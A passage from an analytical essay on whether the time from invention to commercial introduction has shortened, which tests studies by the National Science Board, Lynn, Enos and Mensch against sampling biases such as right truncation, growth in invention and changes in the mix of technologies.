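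| Country | Innovations, 1953–73 | Mean lag, 1953–62 (years) | Mean lag, 1963–73 (years) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 319 | 8.4 | 6.4 | −2.0 |
| United Kingdom | 85 | 5.1 | 7.5 | +2.4 |
| France | 21 | 7.5 | 7.3 | −0.2 |
| West Germany | 33 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.1 |
| Japan | 34 | too few cases | 3.6 | |

The usual explanations for a general acceleration include faster communication, more research and better management of development. These weren't confined to one country, so if they were shortening lags, lags should have fallen in most industrial countries. Among the four countries with figures for both periods, the lag clearly fell only in the United States, and it rose in Britain by more than it fell there.

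Whether the group sped up depends on how the lags are averaged. If each of the four countries counts equally, the mean lag rose slightly, from 6.6 years to 6.7. If each innovation counts equally, it fell from about 7.7 years to about 6.6, because most of the innovations were American. Adding Japan to the second period would lower the country average to 6.1 years, but only because Japan's lags were short.

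Chance could explain most of these changes. The board didn't print standard deviations, but if the lags were as scattered relative to their mean as those in Enos's list, the standard deviation would be between 8 and 9 years. The standard error would then be about 0.9 years for the American change and nearly 2 years for the British one. The American fall is just over twice its standard error, which is the usual test, and the British rise is well short of that. For France and West Germany, with ten or so cases each in the first period, the standard error would be more than 3 years. The countries with the longest and shortest lags in the first period also moved most, and towards each other, which often happens when chance has pushed the first set of averages apart.

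Even in the American sample, a single innovation with a lag of 81 years adds about half a year to the mean of a group of about 150, which is a quarter of the American decline.

### A second look at the American cases

The National Science Board also published averages for 277 of the American innovations, those from selected manufacturing industries, divided into three periods instead of two. The mean lag was 7.8 years for 1953–59, 6.9 years for 1960–66 and 7.2 years for 1967–73. With this somewhat smaller sample and different period boundaries, the lag fell by 0.6 years overall instead of 2, and all of that fall came between the first two periods.

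The lag lengthened by 0.3 years in the latest period, but this may have been due to chance, because with about 90 cases in each period the chance error is more than a year. The board noted a suggestion that federal regulation might have contributed to the increase.

Grouping inventions by introduction date can also make lags seem to fall when inventors become more productive. Suppose inventors produce ten inventions a year, half of which take 2 years to reach the market and half 12. Five quick ones and five slow ones then arrive each year, with an average lag of 7 years. If output doubles to 20 inventions a year, ten quick ones arrive each year after the first two years, but the number of slow ones stays at five for another ten. During those ten years the average lag is 5.3 years, although no invention reaches the market any faster. The average returns to 7 once the slow inventions from the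 larger cohorts arrive.

Something like this may have happened in the United States. Inflation-adjusted spending on research and development rose by about half between 1960 and 1968 and then levelled off. If inventions followed spending, then for a few years an unusually large share of the inventions reaching the market would have been recent, and the average lag would have dropped and then recovered. The manufacturing figures do drop and recover, though the changes are small enough to be due to chance.

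The share of American innovations that the innovating companies themselves classified as radical breakthroughs also fell by nearly half between 1953–59 and 1967–73. Industries that spent heavily on research had shorter lags than the others in all three periods. A shift away from radical products, or towards research-heavy industries, could therefore lower the average American lag even if no kind of product reached the market faster.

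### Why Gellman's lags are so much shorter than Lynn's

The board introduced its manufacturing figures with Lynn's averages for his three periods. Gellman's average of about 7 years is half of Lynn's postwar average of 14, but this doesn't show that the lag halved, because Lynn measured a different interval, starting at the basic discovery.

Gellman's starting point, the first conception of the innovation, was probably later than Lynn's, although it sounds at least as early. When the companies described where the technology for each product had come from, they covered only the years between conception and market introduction and left out earlier research. "Conception" therefore seems to have meant the idea for a particular product, at about the time a company began to work on it. If so, Gellman's average should be compared with that of Lynn's commercial development period, which was also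 7 years. On that reading the two studies agree, and neither shows much change in the time it takes to turn a definite product idea into a product on sale.

The board referred readers to Mansfield for other evidence, and to case studies that Battelle had completed for the National Science Foundation in 1973. The Battelle studies are probably the small sample that Klein later cited as showing that the time from invention to commercial introduction had not shortened.

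### The missing lag figures in the next report

The National Science Board's next volume, *Science Indicators 1976* (1977), still used Gellman's innovations. Its index lists tables of them by country, industry, company size and radicalness, but no table of the time from invention to introduction. The board explains in the volume's introduction that it dropped a few indicators after evaluating their "usefulness, statistical significance, and reliability". It doesn't name them, so we can't be sure it dropped the lag for any of these reasons, but small samples and uncertain invention dates would have been good reasons to do so.

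The board also made large revisions to some of its classifications. Between the earlier volume and the later one, the share of innovations classified as goods for producers fell from 62 to 47 percent for the United States and from 89 to 72 percent for Britain. The board had first classified French innovations almost entirely as goods for producers or consumers, with 10 percent for government, but later described them as often aimed at government. A product's intended buyer is easier to establish than the year in which somebody first thought of it, so the invention dates may have been unreliable too.

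In 1979 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the indicators in the 1976 volume. GAO's *Science Indicators* (1979) mainly criticised the board for barely interpreting its numbers. It also advised the board to decide what it wanted to measure before generating the data, and to separate science more clearly from technology. The 1976 volume did not include the lag figures, but the advice applies to them too, because a lag that starts at "first conception" is hard to interpret until someone decides whether that means a scientific idea, a working device or a company project.

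### Mensch's basic innovations

In his 1975 book *Das technologische Patt*, published in English as *Stalemate in Technology*, Mensch tried to show that radical innovations come in bursts. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had argued in 1939 that capitalist economies grow in waves of about 50 years, and that bursts of radical innovation, such as the railways, set off each upswing. Simon Kuznets replied a year later that Schumpeter had not shown that such bursts occur. Mensch collected what he called basic innovations, which open up a new field of industry instead of improving an existing one. Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, gives the example of replacing a horse-drawn car with a railway instead of building a better horse-drawn car. For each basic innovation, Mensch recorded when it was invented and when it first reached the market.

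Mensch counted the basic innovations by introduction date and found that they clustered in the depressions of the 1880s and 1930s. According to Ayres (1989), in *Technological Transformations and Long Waves*, Mensch's explanation is that investors avoid risky long-term ventures while business is good, because they can make money from what already exists, and become more willing to try something new when growth stops. Mensch applied this idea to the Great Depression in *Stalemate in Technology, 1925-1935*. He argued that for too many years firms had introduced innovations that rationalised existing production and too few that expanded it, until the economy stagnated and became ready for a new spurt of basic innovations.

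Rothwell (1980), in *Technology, Structural Change and Manufacturing Employment*, pointed out that Mensch's inventions are more evenly spread over time than his innovations. If inventions arrive steadily but, as the theory holds, reach the market only in certain years, the lag depends mostly on how long an invention has to wait for the next of those years.

Suppose, for example, that a bunch of innovations reaches the market in 1935, and that the inventions behind it date from 1895, 1905, 1915 and 1925. Their lags are 40, 30, 20 and 10 years, which shrink only because the later inventions were made closer to 1935. An invention from 1940 might have to wait for the next bunch, half a century after the first. It would then reach the market in 1985, with a lag of 45 years, too late to be included in a list published in 1975.

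Mensch's theory predicts that lags will shorten as a bunch of innovations approaches and then jump back up, so a decline within his list may not mean that people had become better at bringing inventions to market. Showing a lasting acceleration would require comparing whole bunches, and his list, which covers the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, has only about three of them.

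### Marchetti's curves

Cesare Marchetti, a physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, used Mensch's list to develop a forecasting method. *Society as a Learning System* (Marchetti, 1980) proposed that societies learn in much the same way as individuals do. Such learning often follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Marchetti plotted each wave of Mensch's inventions as one such curve and the innovations that followed as another. If both follow logistic curves, one can fit a curve to the early part of a new wave and predict when the rest will arrive.

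The formula for the curve shows where the apparent acceleration comes from. The share of a wave's inventions that inventors have made by year *t* is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(t − m)))

where *m* is the midpoint of the wave and *a* is its steepness. Solving for the year in which the share reaches a given value *f* gives

t = m + (1/a) × ln(f / (1 − f)).

Innovations have their own midpoint and steepness. If inventions reach the market in the order in which inventors made them, the lag for the invention at position *f* in the wave is the difference between the two years:

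lag = (m₂ − m₁) + (1/a₂ − 1/a₁) × ln(f / (1 − f))

where 1 stands for inventions and 2 for innovations. Innovations are more tightly bunched, so their curve is steeper and the second bracket is negative. The lag therefore falls steadily from the start of each wave to its end. With midpoints 30 years apart, and values of 10 years for 1/a₁ and 5 years for 1/a₂, the lag is 41 years for an invention a tenth of the way through the wave and 19 years for one nine-tenths of the way through. In the next wave it starts high again.

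The curves are risky to extrapolate. A forecaster who extends the falling lags from the end of one wave will predict very short lags just when the pattern implies that they are about to jump. The ceiling is also hard to estimate early in a wave, because a logistic curve at first looks much like exponential growth. The first few innovations are therefore little guide to how many will follow or when the midpoint will come.

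Haustein and Neuwirth (1982) tested the regularity with more data in *Long Waves in World Industrial Production, Energy Consumption, Innovations, Inventions, and Patents*. They worked at the same institute, and wrote that recent studies had found a rhythm in inventions and innovations that "works exactly like a clock with an accelerating mechanism". They expanded Mensch's 90 cases to 182 and looked for logistic curves and regular cycles.

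They found the logistic pattern in inventions only for 1738–1860, 1930–50 and 1950–66, and in innovations only for 1859–1908, 1909–30 and 1950–66. They found none in industrial production, patents or energy use, and said they had doubts about the regular patterns described by both Mensch and Marchetti. They did not find a dominant 50-year cycle in any single series, though a weaker one appeared when they compared pairs of series. They still believed that the cycles were getting shorter, but the average lags they reported cover the whole sample, so they can't show a trend.

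Haustein and Neuwirth's 182 innovations took a mean of 30.2 years from invention to introduction, with a standard deviation of 26.1 years. The accounting machine, for example, took 72 years, and conveyor-belt production took 7. With that many cases, the chance error of the mean is only about 2 years, yet the mean is more than four times Gellman's. Haustein and Neuwirth generally counted from the first major patent application to first production or market introduction, and many of their cases were much older. The gap of about 23 years between the two averages is as large as the entire decline in Lynn's table. Comparing an early average from one list with a late average from another can therefore show a large acceleration that is due only to the change of list.

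### The dispute over the list

The economists John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete criticised Mensch's data in 1981. Kleinknecht reports that they questioned whether his source was representative, how he selected cases from it and how he dated each innovation. Other economists, including Mansfield, were also sceptical.

All three objections matter for lags as well as for bunching. Someone deciding which innovations are "basic" can unintentionally include more from the periods where the theory expects them. The choice of introduction year can change an innovation's lag and move it into a different bunch. Kleinknecht noticed, for example, that one list dates the steamship from the first commercially successful vessel and another from the first Atlantic crossing.

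Kleinknecht accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that Mensch had undercounted basic innovations in the early years of economic upswings, which made the bunches look narrower and more closely tied to depressions than they were. But he thought the basic idea still held. To reduce the effect of any one compiler's judgement, he pooled Mensch's list with those of Haustein and Neuwirth and of the Dutch economist Jacob van Duijn, for 311 cases in all. Each innovation counted once for every list it appeared on.

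He then compared the average number of basic innovations a year in periods when he expected many and periods when he expected few. He took the periods from an earlier study of economic growth and moved them back 12 years, assuming that innovations come before the growth they cause. He therefore expected many innovations in roughly 1881–1901 and 1927–62. The differences were too large to be random. Leads of 10 and 15 years gave similar results, but he found very little evidence of waves before the mid-nineteenth century.

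Kleinknecht was answering a paper by the economist Solomos Solomou, who had tested some of the same lists in 1986 and found only random variation. Kleinknecht replied that Solomou had missed van Duijn's broad waves because he looked for them using Mensch's narrow periods. That is a fair point, but the 12-year lead in Kleinknecht's own test seems to have come from his earlier work on similar innovation lists, which would make it easier for the pooled list to pass. The lists are also not fully independent, since both of the later compilers knew Mensch's list, so pooling can average out their separate mistakes but not the ones they share.

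By then Clark, Freeman and Soete had conceded that innovations might bunch in certain periods, though they disagreed about the cause. Freeman and his colleagues put more weight on what happens after introduction. As Ayres explains their account, a boom can come from the spread of technologies that firms had tentatively introduced much earlier and that needed years of improvement before many people wanted them. Rothwell thought outside events also mattered, and pointed to the political situation of the 1930s and the Second World War, when governments spent heavily to turn existing knowledge into synthetic materials, drugs and electronics in a fairly short time. If that is why lags were short in those years, they needn't have stayed short in peacetime.

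Kleinknecht counted how many innovations reached the market each year but did not use the dates of the inventions behind them, so his test can't show whether lags changed. Any of three things could have produced the same high count for the 1930s. Inventors might have been unusually productive a decade or two earlier, in which case the typical lag need not have changed. Firms might have cleared a backlog of old inventions, which would make the lags longer than usual, or hurried recent inventions to market, which would make them shorter.

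## Testing whether the closing date of a study creates the trend

When a study groups cases by invention date, the recent groups leave out inventions that hadn't reached the market by the study's closing date. That alone can make the lag from invention to market seem to shorten. A study that closes in 1980 can include an invention from 1900 that took 60 years to reach the market, but not one from 1970 that will take as long.

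Statisticians call this loss of slow recent cases right truncation. Epidemiologists often encounter it when they estimate how long a disease takes to develop while an outbreak is still going on. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, give the example of data on people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in the data only if they died in under 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died in under 5. The average time to death in the data would therefore be shorter for the later patients even if the disease hadn't changed. Right truncation also occurs in records of when competitors entered a market, when countries adopted a technology and when patents cited a scientific paper.

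### How a constant lag comes to look like a falling one

Suppose the distribution of true lags, with mean m, never changes. An invention's window, w, is the number of years between the invention and the study's closing date. The study includes an invention only if its lag is w or less.

The closing date's effect on the average lag depends on how widely lags vary. A convenient assumption is that they follow an exponential distribution, in which an invention not yet on the market has the same chance of reaching it in any year, however long it has waited. This produces many short lags and a few very long ones. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, and Enos's list comes fairly close to that, with a standard deviation of 16.3 years and a mean of 13.6.

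A share p = e^(−w/m) of inventions take longer than w years, so the study misses them. An invention that is still waiting after w years will wait another m years on average, because its chances haven't changed. The missing inventions therefore have a mean lag of w + m. The true mean is the average of the observed mean, x, and the mean of the missing cases, weighted by their shares:

m = (1 − p) × x + p × (w + m)

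Solving for x gives

x = m − w / (e^(w/m) − 1)

The table applies this to a study that closes in 1980, with a true mean of 20 years and a true median of 13.9.

| Year of invention | Window (years) | Share missing | Observed mean (years) | Observed median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 80 | 2% | 18.5 | 13.5 |
| 1930 | 50 | 8% | 15.5 | 12.3 |
| 1960 | 20 | 37% | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| 1970 | 10 | 61% | 4.6 | 4.4 |

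The observed mean falls by three quarters, although the true lag is the same throughout. The median falls by about two thirds, so using it removes little of the false decline, even though it is usually the safer summary of skewed data.

With a short window, the observed mean is also almost useless for estimating the true mean. If the window is 10 years, true means of 10, 20 and 40 years give observed means of 4.2, 4.6 and 4.8 years. All three are a little under half the window, and a few dozen cases would be too few to distinguish them.

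Growth in the number of inventions makes the problem worse for any group that covers several years. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (Pellis, Scarabel, Stage and colleagues, 2020) notes that exponential growth in an epidemic adds to the excess of short delays near the end of the data. If the number of inventions per year rose during the 1960s, more of the decade's inventions came from its last years, which left the least time for commercial introduction before the study closed.

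### Enos's list with equal windows

In Enos's thirty later cases, the mean lag falls from 24 years for inventions of 1852–1912 to 8 years for those of 1918–45. His newest source dates from 1958, and the average invention in the 1918–45 group dates from about 1932, so it had about 26 years to reach the market and be counted. If the true mean had stayed at 24 years, the formula gives an observed mean of about 11 years for that group. Truncation could therefore account for roughly 13 years of the 16-year fall.

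A simpler check doesn't depend on the exponential assumption behind that estimate. The latest invention on the list, the long-playing record, dates from 1945, so every invention had at least 13 years to reach the market before the list closed. Counting only lags of 13 years or less therefore applies the same limit to both groups. This leaves 7 of the 12 early inventions and 15 of the 18 later ones, with mean lags of 7.6 and 6.8 years, a fall of less than one year instead of 16.

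This check can't show whether very slow inventions became rarer, because it removes them. Five of the early inventions took 25 years or more to reach the market. About nine of the later ones, roughly half, were invented at least 25 years before the study's closing date, and none took that long. This is some evidence of a real change, but the group is small, and several of its inventions were made not much more than 25 years before the closing date.

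### Growth in invention and grouping by introduction date

Grouping inventions by introduction date avoids right truncation, but a surge in invention can then lower the average lag for a while, as may have happened in Gellman's American cases. The size of this bias depends on how fast the number of inventions is growing.

Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, derive the equivalent bias for infections. Investigators often trace a patient back to the person who infected them and measure the time between the two infections. During a growing epidemic, this overstates how quickly people pass on the disease, because recently infected people outnumber those infected long ago. If the epidemic grows at rate r, the frequency of intervals of length t in the data is reduced by a factor of e^(−rt).

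The same factor applies to inventions that grow in number at rate g. Products with a lag of t years came from inventions made t years ago, when there were fewer inventions by a factor of e^(−gt). Under the exponential assumption, the frequency of a lag of t years is proportional to e^(−t/m), so in the products now reaching the market it is proportional to

e^(−gt) × e^(−t/m) = e^(−t(1/m + g))

This is another exponential distribution, with a shorter mean:

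observed mean = 1 / (1/m + g) = m / (1 + gm)

If the true mean is 20 years, the observed mean is also 20 when the number of inventions is steady, 14.3 when it grows by 2 percent a year, 10 when it grows by 5 percent, and 33 when it shrinks by 2 percent.

A constant growth rate doesn't create a trend. If the number of inventions grows by 2 percent a year for a century, the observed mean is too low, but it is 14.3 years in every decade. The observed mean falls only if growth speeds up, and it rises if growth slows down. The formula applies only when growth has been steady for much longer than the typical lag. After a change in the growth rate, the observed mean takes decades to settle at its new level.

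### Can growth explain Lynn's figures?

Lynn's incubation figures are a good test of this, because he seems to have sorted his innovations by the year commercial development began, which is when incubation ends. Right truncation therefore doesn't affect them, but growth in invention could. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress printed average incubation periods of 30, 16 and 9 years for his three groups.

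Suppose that the true mean was 30 years throughout, and that the first group was free of bias. The formula can be written as 1/observed = 1/m + g, where m is the true mean and g is the annual growth rate in the number of inventions. To produce the observed mean of 16 years in the second group, g must be 1/16 − 1/30, or 2.9 percent a year. To produce the observed mean of 9 years in the third, g must be 1/9 − 1/30, or 7.8 percent a year, which would double the number of inventions every nine years.

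Patents are a rough guide to whether the number of inventions grew that fast. The US Patent Office counted about 12,000 patents granted in 1870, 25,000 in 1900, 45,000 in 1930 and 42,000 in 1940. The number grew by 2.4 percent a year from 1870 to 1900 and by 2 percent a year from 1900 to 1930, then fell slightly. Growth of 2 percent a year would reduce an average of 30 years to 19, which is most of the drop to Lynn's second figure.

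This explanation works only if the number of inventions wasn't already growing before the first group, but patents were growing then, slightly faster than they did later. If growth affected the first group too, the explanation requires a growth rate 2.9 percentage points higher for the second group than for the first, and 7.8 points higher for the third. Patent growth instead slowed, and it had stopped by the time of the third group. That should have raised the average again, but Lynn's average fell to 9 years.

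Patents may be a poor measure of the major inventions Lynn studied. Industrial laboratories expanded quickly between the wars, and the number of major inventions could have grown faster than the number of patents. Even so, growth of 7.8 percent a year would have meant about 4.5 times as many major inventions after 20 years. The formula can also give implausible results. With patent growth of 2.4 percent, it implies a true mean incubation of more than 100 years for the first group. Growth in invention probably lowered some of Lynn's averages, but it is unlikely to explain the fall from 30 years to 9.

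Two cases suggest that chance and dating are still better explanations. They appear in chronologies that PRC reproduced, which use Lynn's stages and very probably come from his study. The aeroplane's incubation lasted 6 years, from the Wright brothers' demonstration that it was feasible in 1903 to the US Army's first order in 1909, in a group that averaged 30 years. For machine tools controlled by punched cards or tape, incubation lasted 18 years, from a patent in 1930 to the Air Force contract that began development in 1948, which is twice the average for their group. From these two cases alone, incubation would seem to have tripled.

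The machine-tool chronology also lists a 1916 patent for a cloth-cutting machine controlled by a perforated roll, but classes it as basic research. Counting from that patent would make the incubation period 32 years.

Lynn's commercial development periods are open to a different bias. Development follows the date he used to sort the innovations, so right truncation does apply. Development in the last group began between 1945 and 1950, and the study ended in about 1965, leaving windows of 15 to 20 years. If the true mean was 7 years throughout, the truncation formula gives an observed mean of 5.0 to 5.8 years, and Lynn's figure for the group was 5. The closing date could therefore explain most of the small fall in development time, although its effect would be weaker if development times varied less than an exponential distribution implies.

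### Lists that start at a fixed date

A fixed starting date can have the opposite effect. Suppose a historian lists only inventions made since 1900 and groups them by introduction date. The longest possible lag is then 10 years for a product introduced in 1910 and 80 years for one introduced in 1980. If the number of inventions is steady and the true mean lag is 20 years, the observed means are the same as in the earlier table but in reverse order. They rise from 4.6 years for products introduced in 1910 to 8.4 for 1920, 15.5 for 1950 and 18.5 for 1980. Lags seem to have quadrupled, which could easily hide a real shortening.

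Statisticians call this left truncation. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) deals with it in records of how long doctors take to report cases of a disease, by ignoring the early reports until the records go back at least as far as the longest possible delay. This loses little data when delays last a few weeks, but some inventions take 50 years or more to reach the market, so it would discard the first half of a century's data.

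The bias is greatest when a study includes only innovations introduced within a fixed period and groups them by invention date. Gellman's 500 innovations all reached the market between 1953 and 1973. An invention from 1930 could be on that list only if it took between 23 and 43 years, and one from 1965 only if it took 8 years or less. If the true mean lag was 7 years throughout, the mean lag in the list would be about 29 years for inventions from 1930, 9 for those from 1950 and 3 for those from 1965. The National Science Board avoided this bias by grouping the innovations by introduction date, but anyone who re-sorted its list by invention date would find that the lag shortened sharply, even if it had not changed.

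### Remedies when the list includes failures

If a list contains every invention from a period, including those that haven't reached the market, an author can calculate the share that reached it within a fixed time, such as ten years. Under the exponential assumption, that share is 39 percent in every period if the true mean stays at 20 years, and it rises to 63 percent if the mean falls to 10 years. The closing date doesn't affect the comparison as long as the author leaves out inventions less than ten years old at that date.

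Such a list is hard to find. Someone would have to compile it without regard to commercial success, for example by drawing a random sample of patents or laboratory reports from each period and following each one forward. The share would also fall if companies started to patent more ideas they never meant to sell, even if the successful inventions reached the market as quickly as before.

A list that includes unfinished cases can also be used to estimate the whole lag. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes censoring from truncation. A case is right-censored if researchers know that it started but it hadn't finished when the study ended, and truncated if they don't know about it at all. A censored invention still provides information about the lag, which must be longer than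 the time from the invention to the end of the study. An author who drops the unfinished cases loses that information and turns censoring into truncation.

For example, suppose ten inventions are all ten years old. Four reached the market, after 2, 4, 6 and 8 years, and six have not reached it yet. The mean lag for those four is 5 years. But the time spent before reaching the market so far totals 80 years across all ten inventions (20 for the four and 60 for the other six), or 20 years per introduction. Under the exponential assumption, the estimated mean lag is therefore 20 years.

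The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for the same purpose, does not need that assumption. For each year after invention, it divides the number of inventions that reached the market that year by the number still waiting at the start of it. Subtracting the result from one gives the share that remained, and multiplying these yearly shares together gives the proportion still waiting after a given number of years. In the example, the method would give 60 percent still waiting after ten years and no estimate for later years.

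Both methods need the date of each invention, a record of whether it had reached the market by the closing date, and a rule for abandoned inventions. Counting an abandoned invention as still awaiting introduction treats it as if it might yet succeed, which can make the estimated lag far too long. It is better to treat abandonment as a separate outcome and to report how many inventions ended that way.

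### Remedies when the list contains only successes

Most published lists of innovations contain only products that reached the market, so they can't be used to count inventions that had not yet done so. AIDS researchers had the same problem in the 1980s. Many people didn't know they had HIV until they developed AIDS, so researchers couldn't follow a group of newly infected people. Doctors could date the infection in patients who caught HIV from a blood transfusion, but *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* explains that studies could identify only those who had developed AIDS before the study ended. Patients with short incubation periods were therefore over-represented.

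Seaman and colleagues review the methods that came out of this work. One is conditional likelihood, which compares each lag with the lags that the case had time to show. If f(t) is the probability of a lag of t years and F(w) is the probability of a lag of w years or less, each case contributes

f(t) / F(w)

to the calculation. The author multiplies these contributions together and finds the mean lag that makes the product as large as possible. A lag of 8 years is then fairly long for an invention with a 10-year window and short for one with an 80-year window.

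The author can use this method to test for a trend directly, by letting the mean lag rise or fall with the year of invention and checking whether the estimated change is larger than chance would produce. The calculation requires the closing date of the study, both dates for every case, and an assumption about the shape of the distribution, but not the number of inventions made each year. Adding a model of how that number grew makes the estimate more precise. Seaman and colleagues calculated that, in large samples, the gain could be equivalent to having up to 50% more cases. But if the growth model is wrong, the estimated lag may be wrong too.

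A second method works in reverse time, starting with the longest lags. Suppose a study closes in 2010 and covers successful inventions from 1990 and 2000. Of the ten inventions from 1990, six reached the market within ten years and four in the next ten. All nine inventions from 2000 reached it within ten years, because the study closed before any slower ones could be included.

Of the 10 inventions from 1990, 4 took longer than ten years to reach the market, so an estimated 60 percent of lags up to 20 years are ten years or less. This is a better estimate than the 79 percent (15 of 19) found by pooling the two groups, because only the inventions from 1990 had time to take longer than ten years. At 60 percent, the nine successes from 2000 would be part of a total of about 15, so around six more inventions from that year should reach the market by 2020. The full method repeats this step for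 each length of lag and doesn't assume any particular distribution.

In this form, the reverse-time calculation assumes that lags stayed the same, so it can't show that they did. Testing for a trend requires running it separately for different periods and comparing only lags short enough to have been observed in every period. For two periods, this amounts to the equal-window check on Enos's list.

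Lists restricted at both ends need a further correction. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* uses transfusion records for 295 patients, all diagnosed with AIDS between 1982 and 1986, so both very short and very long incubations could be missing. Gellman's list has the same structure, so the same kind of method would suit it.

These corrections can be large. Seaman and colleagues applied several of them to 304 COVID-19 deaths from the start of the British epidemic. The uncorrected average time from symptoms to death was 7.1 days. One family of corrected estimates ranged from 19 to 36 days, depending mainly on how fast the researchers assumed infections were growing.

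Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping cases by their starting event and correcting for truncation, which they consider more robust than grouping by the final event and correcting for growth. They advise against methods that make both corrections at once, because these overcompensate for the missing cases and overestimate the average delay.

### When no correction works

A correction can't recover lags longer than the oldest window in the study. If a field is 15 years old, a list of its successes can't show what share of its inventions will take 20 years or more. Seaman and colleagues explain that without further assumptions, the share could be anything from almost none to almost all. An author can assume a shape for the distribution and extend it beyond the data, but the estimate then depends on the shape. In the COVID-19 example, two common shapes looked much alike over the observed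 range. Yet the estimated share of fatal cases in which the patient survived at least 30 days ranged from 21 to 88 percent across the shapes and methods.

When the window is short, a small change in the observed mean lag can greatly change the exponential formula's estimate of the true mean. With a 10-year window, an observed mean of 4.6 years gives an estimate of 20 years, and an observed mean of 4.8 gives about 40. At 5.0 there is no finite estimate, because the formula gives a mean of half the window only when the lag is infinitely long. One extra slow case in a small sample could move the observed mean that far. Charniga and colleagues report that even the method they recommend performs poorly when growth is very fast and delays are long.

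The corrections also assume that a case is missing only because it fell outside the study's dates. If the compiler preferred famous products or stories of rapid success, the list will be biased in ways the closing date doesn't explain. Lynn also had only about four to seven cases in each group, too few for any method to establish much.

### A checklist for a falling trend

1. Find out whether the author grouped the cases by invention date or by introduction date, and in which years the list starts and ends.
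2. For grouping by invention date, work out the window for the most recent group. If the group's average lag is close to half its window, it is weak evidence about the true lag.
3. Give every group the same window by leaving out longer lags, and see how much of the fall remains.
4. For grouping by introduction date, check whether the number of inventions was growing faster before the later groups than before the earlier ones. Steady growth can't explain a fall.
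5. Look for inventions that hadn't reached the market when the study closed. If the list includes them, compare the shares introduced within a fixed time. If it doesn't, trust a corrected estimate only when the windows are longer than nearly all plausible lags.

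## Testing whether the mix of technologies creates the trend

The average lag from invention to market can fall even if no kind of technology reaches the market faster. Correcting for a study's closing date doesn't rule this out. Companies may have become quicker to give up on slow inventions, so that fewer of these appear on a study's list. Or the later part of the list may contain more of the kinds of invention that had always reached the market quickly.

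### Inventions that failed or were still waiting

Ten of the inventions on Enos's list date from 1852 to 1901. Some took decades to reach the market, including the gyro-compass (56 years), the cotton picker (53) and the zipper (27). The table shows what the average lag for the ten would have been if the list had closed earlier.

| List closed at the end of | Inventions included | Mean lag (years) |
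|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 3 | 7 |
| 1920 | 8 | 18 |
| 1942 | 10 | 28 |

In 1907 the list would have contained only the wireless telegraph, magnetic recording and the safety razor, none of which took more than 9 years. To a historian then, late nineteenth-century inventions would have seemed to reach the market about as quickly as those of 1918–45 seemed to Enos half a century later. That historian would also have included products that people have since forgotten, and we can't know how long those took.

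Failures are harder to allow for. Enos described an innovation as a series of activities, such as raising capital, acquiring a plant and developing a market, any of which can fail. A slow invention spends more years at risk of failure than a quick one, so the inventions that reach the market tend to be quick. This survivorship bias creates a trend only if the risk of failure changes over time.

Suppose that inventions would take a mean of m years to reach the market if nobody gave up on them, and that the lags follow an exponential distribution. If backers abandon the remaining projects at a rate of a per year, the mean lag among the successes is

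observed mean = 1 / (1/m + a)

With m at 20 years and an abandonment rate of 2 percent a year, 71 percent of inventions reach the market, after a mean of 14.3 years. At 5 percent a year, 50 percent reach it, after a mean of 10 years. The average falls by more than four years although no project has moved faster. Observing every group over an equal window wouldn't reveal the cause. An author would also need to know what share of inventions failed, which lists of successes don't include.

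### How much of Lynn's trend could the mix explain?

A composition effect is a change in an average caused by a change in the mix of cases. Figures from Lynn's study, printed by the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, allow a rough test. The industrial innovations in his sample took an average of 34 years from discovery to market, and the consumer innovations took 20. If the sample had shifted from entirely industrial to entirely consumer products, the average would have fallen by 14 years, less than the 23-year fall he reported. A shift from entirely private to entirely federal funding would have lowered it by 12 years, from 31 to 19.

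Adding the 14 and the 12 would be a mistake, because every innovation has both a market and a source of funds. If the federally funded innovations were mostly consumer products, the two comparisons partly measure the same difference.

14 years is not a strict limit on what a change of market could explain either, because each market's average mixes cases from different periods. If Lynn's consumer innovations came mostly from the early years, when lags were long, the gap between consumer and industrial products at any one time was wider than 14 years. If his industrial innovations were the older ones, the gap was narrower, or possibly absent.

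Settling the question would take a table of average lags by market and period. The published figures supply only its totals.

| Market | 1885–1919 | 1920–44 | 1945–64 | All periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | unknown | unknown | unknown | 20 |
| Industrial | unknown | unknown | unknown | 34 |
| Both | 37 | 24 | 14 | 26 |

If the lags fell over time in both the consumer and industrial rows, both kinds of product reached the market faster. If the lags stayed flat in both rows, the change in mix produced the trend.

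The totals alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Suppose that the three periods had seven, seven and six innovations, of which six, two and none were industrial. These counts agree with the 8 industrial and 12 consumer cases that Lynn's averages imply. The next table compares his reported averages with two extreme explanations. In one, the lag depends only on the market and is 34 years for industrial products and 20 for consumer products. In the other, the lag depends only on the period.

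| Group | Industrial cases (assumed) | Reported mean (years) | If only the market mattered | If only the period mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 6 of 7 | 37 | 32 | 37 |
| 1920–44 | 2 of 7 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 1945–64 | 0 of 6 | 14 | 20 | 14 |
| All industrial | 8 of 8 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| All consumer | 0 of 12 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The period alone could account for all five averages, in which case industrial products seemed slow only because most of them were old. The market alone would produce a fall of 12 years instead of 23, and would put the first and last averages off by 5 and 6 years. Those gaps are no larger than the likely chance error for averages of six or seven cases, so they don't rule out the market as the explanation.

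The real mix probably changed less than this. Lynn's last group very probably included an industrial product, the machine tools controlled by punched cards or tape. If one of the group's six cases was industrial and the time to introduction depended only on the market, the group's average would be 22 years, even further from the reported 14.

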